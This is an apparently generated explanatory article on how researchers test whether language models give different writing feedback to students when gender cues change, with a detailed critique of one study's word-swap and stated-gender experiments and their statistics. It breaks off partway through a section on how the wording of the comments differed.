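# Gendered wording and the feedback that language models give students: how tests detect a difference and why users rarely see it

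## Gendered wording, automated feedback and how a difference is tested

Automated writing feedback is the praise, corrections and suggestions for the next draft that software gives on a student's work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easy to get, since a teacher can simply paste in an essay and ask for comments. Researchers have begun to ask whether the same essay gets different feedback when a word in the essay or the request points to a girl instead of a boy.

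One student, arguing in favour of driverless cars, wrote "Imagine a woman is late to work and her hair is a mess", and added that a driverless car would let her sort her papers and fix her hair on the way. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, made a second version in which the person is a man. Both versions make the same argument and contain the same spelling mistakes, so comments on spelling, structure or evidence should mostly be the same. But a teacher might reasonably point out that a woman fretting about her hair is a cliché, and would have less reason to say so about the man, so even here it is not quite obvious that the feedback should be identical.

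### How many teachers use AI for feedback

Fewer teachers use AI for grading or written feedback than the headline figures on AI in schools suggest. Ipsos questioned 545 American school teachers in April and May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), and 62 per cent had used AI for some part of their work. Of those, 15 per cent had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9 per cent of all the teachers surveyed, while 69 per cent had used it to make quizzes, study guides and other classroom materials.

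Teachers' use of AI in the United States grew quickly and then seems to have levelled off. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) cites a survey from autumn 2023 in which nearly one teacher in five was using AI for teaching. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of educators had used it in the past year, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that use had held steady for a year.

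Figures for feedback vary a good deal with the wording of the question. The Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026) surveyed English schools in December 2025 and grouped assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback into one option. Among teachers who used generative AI, 34 per cent in secondary schools and 8 per cent in primary schools ticked that option, or roughly 27 per cent of all secondary teachers and 7 per cent of all primary teachers. Euronews (2025) reported that 31 per cent of teachers in the European Union who use AI generate text for student feedback or messages to parents, which were also combined in one category.

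Fewer teachers report using AI when surveys ask specifically about marking. In the National Education Union's *State of education*, a February 2026 survey of its members in England, 7 per cent used AI for marking, although the share among secondary teachers rose from 6 to 10 per cent in a year. YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers across the UK and found that 8 per cent of those who use AI mark or grade with it, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. The share of all teachers who mark with AI in the United States and England is probably on the order of one in ten, with English secondary schools ahead of primaries. Du and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which one teacher in four assessed student work with generative AI, which now looks high.

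None of these surveys includes students who paste their own essays into a chatbot. Teachers who use AI for grading and feedback are largely working out the rules for themselves. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, found that 58 per cent of American public school teachers get no guidance on using it for these tasks.

### What the model receives, and where gender comes in

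A feedback tool assembles a text, called a prompt, and sends it to a language model. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) wrote a simple prompt for their experiments in *Marked Pedagogies*. It opens with instructions to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that will help the student revise, followed by the writing task and the essay. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is female." The model returned comments, each attached to an excerpt from the essay.

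Whether a real prompt contains such a sentence depends on the product and the teacher. School districts in the United States are trying out specialised tools such as Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo, whose makers promise personalised feedback. According to Tan and colleagues, systems that adapt to the learner usually draw on data about progress and current knowledge, but some also use gender, pronouns or language background, and school databases increasingly link test scores and attendance to demographic records. Wespieser (2026) reports in *From novelty to normal* that most teachers in England use general chatbots instead. With a chatbot, the teacher writes the request, and training in prompt writing encourages teachers to supply context. A natural request such as "Here is Emily's essay, what should she work on next?" reveals the student's gender through both the name and the pronoun.

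A prompt can indicate a student's gender through the student's own writing, through information about the student or through a name. An in-text cue is a gendered word or word ending in the student's essay or question, such as "he" or "mother". In Italian the cue can be a single letter, because an undecided girl calls herself "indecisa" and an undecided boy "indeciso". A stated cue is information in the prompt that states or plainly shows the student's gender, such as "the student is female" or a mention of an all-girls school. A name cue is a first name typical of one gender, with no other indication of the student's gender.

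These cues carry different information. The woman who is late to work is a character, and a boy may have invented her. Swapping her for a man tests how the model responds to words about men and women, whereas adding "the student is female" tests how it responds to a fact about the writer. The Italian ending tests both, since it is part of the wording and also describes the person asking. A name is weaker evidence of the writer's gender than a statement, and some names also suggest ethnicity or social class. A model could respond to all of these cues alike or to only one, so finding no difference with one cue does not rule out a difference with another. Researchers also label the cues inconsistently. Du and colleagues call in-text cues "implicit" and stated cues "explicit", while other researchers use "implicit" for first names.

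### Why researchers alter one essay instead of comparing two groups of students

Comparing a model's comments on essays by real boys and real girls reveals little about how the model treats gender, because the essays themselves will differ. If the girls in the sample write longer essays, choose other examples or make fewer spelling mistakes, the comments ought to differ too. A researcher can adjust for length and for a quality score, but never for everything a reader might notice in a text.

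A counterfactual pair avoids this. It consists of two inputs that are identical except for the gender cue, like the two versions of the late-for-work passage. Topic, length, argument and errors are the same in both, so if the comments differ by more than chance would explain, the cue must have caused the difference.

The claim, though, is limited to the effect of these words on this model's comments and doesn't cover how girls and boys fare overall when they hand in their own, differing work. It also requires that the swap change only the gendered wording. Replacing "he" with "she" throughout can break the grammar or make a true statement about a historical figure false, and a model that criticizes the error is responding to something other than gender. Du and colleagues therefore checked their replacements by hand for grammar and sense.

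### Why the same essay has to go in twice

Chance is a problem here because a language model rarely gives the same answer twice. It produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature can adjust the probabilities before the draw. Low values favour the most likely piece, while a value of 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. One different word early on can change the rest of a comment, so that the first run produces feedback mainly about the introduction and the second mainly about the evidence.

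Researchers can get steadier output by lowering the temperature, but Tan and colleagues left it at the default of 1.0, and Du and colleagues also kept each model's default, reasoning that teachers get this setting when they use the ordinary web versions.

Any two comments will therefore differ, whether or not a word was swapped. Suppose the comments on the "man" and "woman" versions of an essay differ in length by 20 words on average. If the comments also differ by 20 words when the identical essay is submitted twice, the swap has had no effect detectable by this measure. If resubmitting the identical essay produces a difference of only 5 words, the swap probably has had an effect. The difference between a model's responses to the same input is called the re-run baseline. A serious test needs a baseline for each model, measured over many essays, because some models vary more than others.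 Du and colleagues measured theirs by resubmitting 300 unaltered essays. They adapted their method from an earlier study of how models respond to context, which they note had not controlled for this variation.

### Turning comments into numbers

Length is a crude measure because two comments of equal length can give opposite advice. Du and colleagues instead compare meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. A separate model from OpenAI turns each comment into a list of 3,072 numbers.

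The list works like the coordinates of an arrow, and the angle between two arrows shows how similar the texts are. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of that angle:

cosine distance = 1 − (**v** · **w**) / (|**v**| |**w**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For example, if the lists for two texts are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the products are 1 × 0.8 and 0 × 0.6, which add up to 0.8. Both arrows have length 1, so the cosine is 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Two arrows in the same direction have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1.

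Some studies also report the Euclidean distance, which is the length of the straight line between the arrows' tips. If the arrows have length 1, this can be calculated from the cosine distance (here it is the square root of 2 × 0.2, about 0.63), so agreement between the two measures adds no independent evidence.

In a gender test, the embeddings of two comments may differ slightly even when the advice is identical, because comments often quote the essay. If one version of the essay has "she" where the other has "he", the quotations will differ in the same way. The re-run baseline does not account for this, because both runs quote the same pronoun. A distance slightly above the baseline is therefore a reason to read the comments and check whether the advice differs.

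A permutation test checks whether a measured difference could be due to chance. The researcher computes the difference between the two sets of comments, then pools all the comments, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the difference again. Repeating this several thousand times (Du and colleagues used 5,000) shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a difference at least as extreme as the real one, and by convention researchers call a difference statistically significant when that share is below 5 per cent. Shuffling only within each counterfactual pair, though the natural choice, would have no effect, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. Du and colleagues instead shuffle across the whole pool of essays, so their estimate of what chance produces also includes differences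 between comments on different essays.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a difference, because with enough essays even a trivial difference will be significant. Researchers measure size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. If comments average 160 words in one group and 150 in the other, and lengths typically vary by about 40 words, d is 10 / 40, or 0.25. The usual labels are small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8. At a d of 0.25, the groups overlap almost entirely. If lengths follow a bell curve, a random comment from the group with the higher average will be longer than a random comment from the other group only about 57 times in 100. This suggests that a teacher can learn little about the difference from a single response.

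### Change, pattern and harm

Researchers can use distances and p-values to establish whether the feedback changes when the cue changes, but not whether it changes in a consistent way. Swapping the cue might shift the comments on one essay towards grammar and those on the next towards structure, and the average distance would still be large. To find a pattern, researchers have to examine the wording. They can count, for example, how often comments use "you must" and how often they use "you could", then check whether the proportions shift in the same direction across essays.

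Judging whether a patterned change is worse for anyone is harder still, because it requires a view of what good feedback is. Du and colleagues start from the principle that an unbiased model's feedback should not vary systematically when only gender differs. Personalised tools, however, are sold on adapting to the student, and Tan and colleagues note that research on personalisation lists gender among the characteristics that designers have used. It is also not always clear which version of a comment is better. "You must rewrite this paragraph" is blunter than "you could try another opening", but it may be more useful to a student who is stuck. To show harm, a researcher needs a defensible standard for feedback or evidence of what students did with the comments they got.

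If in-text cues led a model to give worse comments on essays about women, a boy who wrote about his mother would get worse comments too. Girls as a group would be worse off only to the extent that they write about women more often than boys do. Research that Du and colleagues cite suggests that students often pick examples that match their own gender.

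## Swapping gendered words in 600 student essays

Students who write about a friend, a parent or a figure in an article can hardly avoid words such as "he", "mother" or "girl". Du and colleagues tested whether these in-text cues change a model's comments. They swapped the gendered words in 600 real essays and changed nothing else. In a separate experiment, they used stated cues, describing the writer in the prompt as a boy or a girl.

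### The essays and the word list

The essays come from AES 2.0, a public collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes what appears to be the same collection under the name ASAP 2.0. American middle and high school students wrote the essays, expert raters scored them, and the data include each writer's gender. Du and colleagues sorted the essays by the gendered words in them, not by the writer's gender, and picked 300 with male words and 300 with female words.

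Gendered words make up 0.84 per cent of the text, or three or four words in a 400-word essay, but some of them matter a good deal to the essay. One assignment is about the Seagoing Cowboys, who looked after livestock on ships bound for Europe after the Second World War. A student wrote about a friend, "All he cares about is Seagoing Cowboys he want to be one". The altered version keeps the error in "want" and reads "All she cares about is Seagoing Cowgirls she want to be one".

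Du and colleagues swapped words using a list of 192 word pairs from earlier research on gender in embeddings. The pairs are mainly pronouns, family words and occupations. The earlier researchers built the list from American labour statistics, substitution rules and the judgements of paid online workers.

Replacing words from a list can easily produce nonsense. In an essay on software that reads emotions from faces, a student describes a girl who moves in with her father after sixteen years with her mother. A program that replaced only the female words would turn this into a boy who moves in with his father after sixteen years with his father. The researchers checked by hand to catch errors like this.

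### What the six models returned

Each model commented once on every original essay and once on its altered version, for a total of 1,200 comments per model. The models were GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Llama-3-8B from Meta, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 built on the Chinese model Qwen. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe older models than the ones students use now.

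Du and colleagues define their statistic as the average cosine distance between the two comments on each essay:

T = (1/300) × [d(x₁, y₁) + d(x₂, y₂) + … + d(x₃₀₀, y₃₀₀)]

x₁ and y₁ are the embeddings of the comments on the first original essay and its altered version, and d is the distance between them. The permutation test recomputes T for 5,000 random splits of all 600 comments. The excess is T minus the average of the shuffled values, so a positive excess means the two sets of comments differ more than chance would explain.

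They ran the same calculation for the re-run baseline, but resubmitted only essays with male words, so the essays with female words have no baseline of their own.

The table shows the results for each model. The column of percentages divides the male-to-female excess by the distance in the re-run test.

| Model | Distance in re-run test | Excess, male to female | Excess as share of re-run distance | Cohen's d, male to female | Excess, female to male | p-value, female to male |
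|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1610 | 0.0094 | 5.8% | 0.257 | −0.0002 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1590 | 0.0091 | 5.7% | 0.283 | −0.0013 | 0.066 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1514 | 0.0084 | 5.5% | 0.294 | −0.0001 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.1512 | 0.0076 | 5.0% | 0.281 | −0.0002 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2050 | 0.0107 | 5.2% | 0.288 | −0.0003 | 0.062 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.1766 | 0.0075 | 4.2% | 0.269 | −0.0003 | 0.061 |

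Changing male words to female ones shifted the comments of all six models, with p-values below 0.001. Changing female words to male ones had no significant effect on any of them. (The figure of −0.0013 for GPT-4o mini is probably a misprint for −0.0003, since the Euclidean distances for the same comments imply a value of about that size.)

The male-to-female effect is too small for anyone to detect by looking at a pair of comments. For GPT-5 mini, it adds 0.0094 to a distance of 0.1610, which widens the angle between two comments from about 33 to 34 degrees.

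The effect is also similar across the six models, with d between 0.257 and 0.294, even though they come from four companies and differ enormously in size. Du and colleagues take the consistency as a sign that the bias is robust. But the six results also share the same essays, the same replacements and the same OpenAI embedding model, and a quirk in any of these would affect all six.

### The re-run distances look wrong

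The re-run test gave a puzzling result that affects how to read all of these numbers. When GPT-5 mini commented twice on the same essays, the average distance was 0.1610, and after shuffling it was 0.1612. Shuffling should pair comments on different essays almost every time, because a comment has only one chance in 599 of being paired with the other comment on the same essay. A shuffled pair, which might have one comment about Venus and one about driverless cars, ought to be much further apart than two comments on one essay. But for all six models, the two averages differ by at most 0.0003.

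Taken literally, the male-to-female result would mean that the comments on the "he" and "she" versions of one essay differ more than the comments on two essays by different students, often on different subjects. It is hard to believe that changing three or four words could have such a large effect.

The method comes from an earlier study by one of the same researchers, and the results there look more as one would expect. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 moments from algebra tutoring sessions and asked three models what a tutor should say next. They then removed one piece of information from the prompt, such as the student's wrong steps, and measured how far the advice moved. Their published procedure shuffles the two sets of embeddings together and pairs them off by position. In 12 of their 15 tests, the advice for the same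 tutoring moment was closer together than the shuffled advice, presumably because both pieces of advice were about the same equation. (The formula they print for the distance leaves out the "one minus", but they interpret the results as distances.)

The figures in the essay study would make more sense if the average covered every combination of comments instead of only the matched pairs. Comparing each of 300 comments with each of 300 others gives 90,000 distances, of which only 300 are between comments on the same essay. The average would then mostly reflect differences between essays, so it would be nearly the same before and after shuffling.

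They would not match exactly. Before shuffling, one combination in 300 is between comments on the same essay. Afterwards it is about one in 599, because the two comments often land in the same set. If comments on the same essay were closer than other comments by 0.1, the average before shuffling would be lower by 0.1 × (1/300 − 1/599), or about 0.0002. This is the difference for GPT-5 mini, and most of the small negative values for the female-to-male swaps are about the same size.

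The p-values also suggest that the averages cover 90,000 combinations rather than 300 distances. For GPT-5 mini, a difference of 0.0002 between two runs had a p-value of 0.036. For a difference that small to be significant, the shuffled averages can vary by only about 0.0001. An average of 300 distances varies roughly 17 times less than a single distance, so the single distances would have to vary by less than 0.002, even though they compare comments on all sorts of essays. An average over 90,000 combinations could plausibly vary that little.

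This explanation does not fit every result. It predicts small negative differences for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3-8B in the re-run test, but their differences are small and positive. Du and colleagues link to their code, and the code would show which average they computed.

It matters because the distances of 0.15 to 0.21 in the first column of the table would then show how far apart comments on different essays lie, rather than how much a model's comments vary when given the same essay twice. The true re-run baseline would be lower, so the effect of the swap would be larger than 4 to 6 per cent of it. A clear excess would also mean that the comments on the altered essays had moved in a shared direction, because random changes in individual comments mostly cancel out in an average over all combinations.

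Du and colleagues also mapped the comments with t-SNE, which compresses the 3,072 numbers into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. For the male-to-female swaps, the comments on the original and altered essays formed separate clusters for every model, whereas for the female-to-male swaps the clusters overlapped. The separation is consistent with a shift shared across the comments, but it is surprising, because one would expect comments to cluster by assignment rather than by a few pronouns. An accidental difference between the two batches, such as in file formatting, could also separate them, which is a good reason to run both versions together in random order.

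#### The effect sizes and p-values in the re-run test

In the table of re-run results, Cohen's d is below 0.02 for four models, but −2.28 for GPT-5 mini and −1.81 for GPT-4o mini. The last two values are very odd, because they would usually indicate very large effects, yet the differences are only 0.0002 and 0.0001. The paper's text still describes the effects as small, with d below 0.02.

The likely explanation is that two different formulas ended up in one column. Borchers and Shou call the following quantity Cohen's d:

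d = (observed average − mean of shuffled averages) / (standard deviation of shuffled averages)

Statisticians would normally call this a z-score. It measures how surprising a result is, and it grows with the number of essays even if the effect stays the same. Borchers and Shou note that a value of about 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. If the shuffled averages follow a bell curve, −2.28 and −1.81 correspond to p-values of about 0.02 and 0.07, reasonably close to the 0.036 and 0.058 in the table. The values of 0.26 to 0.29 for the male-to-female swaps must come from a different formula, since a z-score that low would be far from significant.

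Even those values need some caution. A Cohen's d should have the same sign as the difference it describes, but four models in the female-to-male results have a negative difference and a positive d.

The p-values in the re-run test are a more serious problem. Both sets of comments come from the same essays and the same model, so there is no effect to find, and a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 only about once in twenty tries. Three of the six models fall below it. Du and colleagues mention only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3-8B, which they call marginally significant, but GPT-5 mini is also below 0.05. If the six tests were independent, three or more would fall below 0.05 by chance about twice in a thousand times. The shuffling may be the cause. In the real data, the two comments on an essay are always in different sets, but shuffling often puts both in the same set, so the shuffled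 data don't accurately represent what chance would produce.

This casts doubt on p-values near 0.05, but it cannot explain the male-to-female result. The excess there is at least 25 times as large as the difference between two runs of the same model under the same procedure. Du and colleagues are right that random variation is a poor explanation, and the comments on the altered essays did differ in some way.

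### Repeating the student's words

The difference could arise just because the comments quote the essay's gendered words, which the re-run baseline does not account for. Du and colleagues print a comment from GPT-4o mini that praises the student for being "passionate about the Seagoing Cowgirls". A comment on the original essay would presumably have mentioned the Seagoing Cowboys.

Embeddings are likely to be quite sensitive to such a change. Du and colleagues explain that "man" and "husband" differ from "woman" and "wife" in a consistent way, so an embedding has something like a gender direction. They give this as a reason why embeddings suit the task. But it also means that two comments with the same advice will have different embeddings if one says "she" and the other says "he".

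Researchers who compare texts by counting shared words know this problem well. In *Bring Your Own Prompts*, Bouchard (2024) describes a model that answers "then he drove his car to work" in one case and "then she drove her car to work" in the other. The sentences differ only in gender, but just five of the seven words match, so a measure of the longest shared sequence of words gives 5/7, or 0.71. He therefore advises masking gendered words before the comparison by replacing pairs such as "he" and "she" with the same neutral marker, which raises the score to 1. He gives this advice for two measures of word overlap but not for cosine similarity, although echoed gendered words affect that as well.

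Du and colleagues do not describe any masking. In response to the objection about quotations, they point out that their shuffled sets are built from comments on all the essays, so the differences expected by chance already include variation from quoting.

This answer works well if they compared matched pairs, as they describe. Shuffled pairs quote two different essays, which adds far more distance than changing "cowboys" to "cowgirls", so the echo could hardly make matched pairs differ more than shuffled ones. The answer fails if they averaged over all combinations, because the ordinary differences between quotations are then about equally large before and after shuffling and cancel out. The pronouns do not cancel, because one set contains mostly "he" and the other mostly "she" before shuffling, while each set contains a mixture afterwards.

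The female-to-male swaps are evidence that echoing is not the whole explanation. A comment on the altered driverless car essay can quote "a man" as easily as a comment on the original can quote "a woman". If echoing alone moved the embeddings, these swaps should also have produced an excess, but they produced none for any of the six models.

This is not decisive, however, because feedback is more likely to repeat some gendered words than others. It is almost impossible to comment on an essay about the Seagoing Cowboys without using their name. But the woman who is late for work is just one example in an argument about cars, so a comment on that essay's structure or spelling need not mention her. If the essays with male words are more often about men, while those with female words only mention women in passing, feedback could repeat the gendered words much more often in the first set.

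A researcher could easily measure the size of the echo by swapping the gendered words in each comment on an original essay and computing the comment's embedding again. The advice would be the same in both versions, so any shift would come from the words alone. If that shift were close to the 0.0075 to 0.0107 in the table, a change in advice could explain little of the difference. If it were much smaller, the case for a real change in advice would be considerably stronger.

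### Why one direction and not the other

Du and colleagues find that changing male words to female ones alters the feedback, while the reverse swap does not. The difference between the two results is clear enough, but their conclusion that the models respond asymmetrically to gender does not follow from it.

Cosine distance is the same in both directions, and the model's input does not identify which version a student wrote and which one a researcher made. If all the students in the first set had written the versions about girls, and the researchers had changed the wording to make them about boys, the texts and distances would have been the same, but the label would have been "female to male".

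So the asymmetry must come from the essays, which are different in the two sets and may vary in subject, in the number of words to swap or in the role the gendered words play. The asymmetry could still reflect something about gender, for instance if students write different kinds of stories about men and women, but it does not show that models react more strongly when a woman replaces a man than when a man replaces a woman.

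Another possibility is that the altered texts sound less natural in one set than in the other. The Seagoing Cowboys were a real group, so "Seagoing Cowgirls" contradicts the article the students had read. A model whose training data included the group may correct the name or treat it as the student's mistake. Changing the woman who is late for work into a man produces an ordinary sentence. So does changing "she" to "he" for the author of the Venus article, unless the model's training data included who wrote it. These are only a few examples, and nobody has published a count of how many altered essays in each set read oddly.

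In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), researchers altered the gender in biographies and asked people to rate the results for readability and grammar. The ratings suggested that changing a woman into a man may have made the biographies harder to read. This does not explain the essay results, because the feedback changed with the opposite swap and the researchers did not simply swap words from a list. But it does show that the two directions may not produce equally natural text.

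Du and colleagues relate their asymmetry to earlier findings. Translation models often keep masculine forms when a stereotypically male profession appears with a feminine pronoun, and GPT models attribute male stereotypes to women more readily than female stereotypes to men. Neither finding really predicts the result. A model that tends to keep masculine forms should react less when "he" becomes "she", and if a model readily associates women with male roles, there is little reason to expect its feedback to change much when "cowboy" becomes "cowgirl".

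The simplest check would be to break the results down by assignment. If the excess disappears once the cowboy essays are removed, the cause is that assignment and its vocabulary. If it persists across the essays on driverless cars, facial coding and Venus, it needs a more general explanation. The same analysis could compare essays where the swap changed one word with essays where it changed ten.

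### A cleaner test

For the essays with male words, Du and colleagues already have the data for a better test. They have three comments from each model on every essay: one on the original, one on the original submitted again, and one on the altered version. For each essay, they could subtract the distance between the two comments on the original from the distance between the first comment and the comment on the altered version:

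difference = d(original, altered) − d(original, re-run)

If the swap has no effect, the re-run comment and the comment on the altered version are interchangeable, and the differences will average about zero. The permutation test exchanges these two comments at random within each essay and recomputes the average. Unlike a swap within a single pair, this exchange can change the result, because the first comment stays in place. Every comparison is within one essay, so differences in topic and writing quality between essays don't affect it. The essays with female words would need 300 additional comments per model.

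This would show whether the swap changes the feedback on average. Testing whether it changes the feedback on a particular essay requires many comments on each version. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed a general method for this in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They object to the common practice of comparing one answer to the original prompt with one answer to the changed prompt, because a model's answers vary randomly even when the prompt stays the same.

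To apply Rauba and colleagues' method to an essay, a researcher could collect 20 comments on the original and 20 on the altered version. The similarities within the 190 pairs of comments on the original show how much the model's comments vary when the essay stays the same. Comparing each comment on the original with each comment on the altered version gives another 400 similarities. If the swap has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The method measures the difference between them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

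They then shuffle the 40 comments, split them into two new groups of 20 and repeat the calculation. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least as large a difference) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The test shuffles the comments rather than the similarities because the similarities are not independent. One unusual comment on the original essay lowers 19 of the 190 similarities at once, and counting these as separate pieces of evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

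This method would require six models to write 144,000 comments, 20 on each version of 600 essays, compared with 7,200 in the original word-swap experiment. Running 600 tests per model at the 5 per cent level would also produce about 30 significant results by chance, so the researcher has to correct for the number of tests, which the framework of Rauba and colleagues allows. A sample of 50 essays, chosen to cover all the assignments, might be a sensible compromise.

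More comments do not solve the echo problem, however. Rauba and colleagues also use cosine similarity between embeddings, so if every comment on the altered essay says "cowgirls", their test will correctly find a difference unrelated to the advice. The gendered words in the comments therefore need to be masked first, but masking can also hide relevant information. If a model objects that the woman worrying about her hair is a stereotype, masking removes the word that explains the objection. It makes sense to report the results with and without masking and to read the comments for which they disagree.

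Testing the direction of the difference requires different essays. A researcher could start with essays that mention "a driver" or "my friend" without giving a gender, and write a male and a female version of each. Neither version would then have the advantage of being the student's own wording. Submitting the neutral original as well would show whether the comments on it are closer to those on the male or the female version, which comparing only the two gendered versions cannot show.

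## Telling the model that the writer is a boy or a girl

In their second experiment, Du and colleagues left the 600 essays as the students wrote them and changed only the prompt. This avoided odd wording caused by swapped words, such as "Seagoing Cowgirls". They gave each essay to each of the six models three times, with a different introduction each time. One introduction mentioned an all-boys school and continued, "Your student, John, submitted the following essay for his assignment." Another used Emily, "her" and an all-girls school, and a neutral version used Alex, "their" and a mixed school. Each model therefore wrote 1,800 comments.

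An essay can still contradict what the model is told about its writer, for example if the writer mentions being a girl but is introduced as John from an all-boys school. Du and colleagues do not mention removing such essays, although most essays about driverless cars or Venus probably contain no hint of the writer's gender.

### Three models responded and three did not

The table uses the same statistic as the word-swap experiment, the excess over shuffled comments.

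| Model | Excess, John and Emily | p-value | Cohen's d | Excess, John and Alex | Excess, Emily and Alex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0070 | below 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.0044 | 0.0056 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0164 | below 0.001 | 0.618 | 0.0131 | 0.0163 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0295 | below 0.001 | 1.192 | 0.0234 | 0.0205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.0001 | 0.890 | 0.000 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | −0.0001 | 0.910 | 0.000 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |
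| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.0002 | 0.880 | 0.000 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |

GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B wrote detectably different comments for John, Emily and Alex. The other three models did not. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower values of d for the three affected models, but those come from the Euclidean distances.)

By the usual labels, the effect is small for GPT-5 mini, medium for GPT-4o mini and large for Llama-3-8B. If d has its usual meaning, Llama's value of 1.19 implies that the distance between a comment for John and one for Emily exceeds a shuffled distance about 80 times in 100. But the effect counts as large partly because distances between Llama's comments don't vary much. Adding 0.0295 to the model's re-run distance of 0.1766 only widens the angle from about 35 to 37 degrees.

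The p-values for the three unaffected models, all 0.88 or more, look unusually high. When there is no effect, p-values should fall evenly between 0 and 1, so three independent tests would all come out that high only about once in 600 tries. The p-values also fit poorly with those from the word-swap experiment, where a difference of −0.0002 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen had a p-value of 0.081. Here the same difference, between John and Alex, has a p-value of 0.889, even though this experiment used twice as many essays, which should make a difference easier to detect. Du and colleagues probably analyzed the two experiments slightly differently.

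The test would have caught an effect in DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini as large as those in the three affected models, but it could have missed a weaker one. An excess of 0.0002 has a p-value of 0.889, which implies that chance typically moves the average by about 0.0014 and that an excess of about 0.003 would be significant. The smallest excess in the three affected models was 0.0044.

Du and colleagues suggest that the unaffected models have guardrails that filter out or ignore stated gender. These models could also write the same comments for boys and girls because a name and a school have little to do with the quality of an essay. Reasoning may also reduce the effect. The two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini all write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they have the four smallest effects. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B answer directly and have the two largest. The six models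 also differ in size, age and maker, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning is the cause. A researcher could test this by running one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

### Name, pronoun and school change together

Emily's prompt differs from John's in the name, the pronoun and the type of school, so nobody can tell which of the three changed the comments. The name alone could be enough, since *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reports that the distribution of ChatGPT's responses shifts when only the user's first name changes. The school could also matter, because single-sex schools are often private or selective, and a model may associate them with stronger students. That association could explain why the comments for John and Emily both differ from those for Alex, but not why they differ from each other.

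The comments may also differ only because they address the student by name, since "Hi Emily" and "Hi John" would shift the embeddings as echoed pronouns can. The figures for Alex give this explanation some support. If a model responded only to gender, and treated Alex as somewhere between a boy and a girl, the embeddings of Alex's comments should lie between those of the other two sets. An embedding midway between two others is half as far from each as they are from one another in a straight line, and about a quarter as far by cosine distance. Yet in the three affected models, the excess between Alex and either of the others is 63 to 99 per cent of the excess between John and Emily. The three prompts therefore shifted the embeddings in three different directions, as would happen if the comments contained three different names.

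A model that reacted separately to the mixed school could produce the same pattern, so this is only a clue. Masking the names in the comments and computing the embeddings again would show how much of the effect remains. To separate the cues, a researcher could test Emily's name, "her" and the all-girls school one at a time. The researcher would also need many boys' and girls' names, since John and Emily may suggest more than gender.

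Du and colleagues already had a better neutral comparison than Alex, because in the word-swap experiment every model commented on all 600 original essays with no information about the student. Comparing those comments with the ones given to John and Emily would show whether a model treats one of the two more like an unidentified student.

A study from Vienna avoided the problem with schools but measured grades instead of comments. In *Wenn das Geschlecht (k)eine Rolle spielt*, Kraus, Zivkovic and Mayer (2026) had GPT-4.5 grade each of five seminar papers 200 times, half under a woman's name with the title "Frau" and half under a man's name with "Herr". On the Austrian scale, where 1 is the best grade and 5 is a fail, the papers averaged 1.98 under men's names and 1.96 under women's names. The difference was not significant (p = 0.083, d ≈ 0.11).

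This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than one might expect from 1,000 gradings. GPT-4.5 gave a 2 in 95.9 per cent of cases, which left little room for a difference to appear. It gave a 3 only six times, always to a man, and those six grades account for more than half of the gap between the averages. Kraus and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.031 for this pattern and rightly treat it with caution because there are so few cases. GPT-4.5 also wrote feedback on every paper, but the researchers did not analyse its wording, which could differ considerably even between students with the same grade.

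### Exclamations, pronouns and academic words

To find out what had changed in the comments, Du and colleagues chose examples for two researchers to read and interpret independently. They also ran word counts on 50 comments per group. They did this for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, which had responded to both kinds of cue.

Under female cues, the comments were chattier and more enthusiastic. GPT-4o mini told Emily that her writing was "fantastic!" and her voice "a real asset!", but told John that he had "tackled an interesting topic". The comments to Emily also praised her enthusiasm and genuine interest. Du and colleagues describe the comments under male cues as more abstract and expository, with more academic vocabulary and more attention to technical skill.

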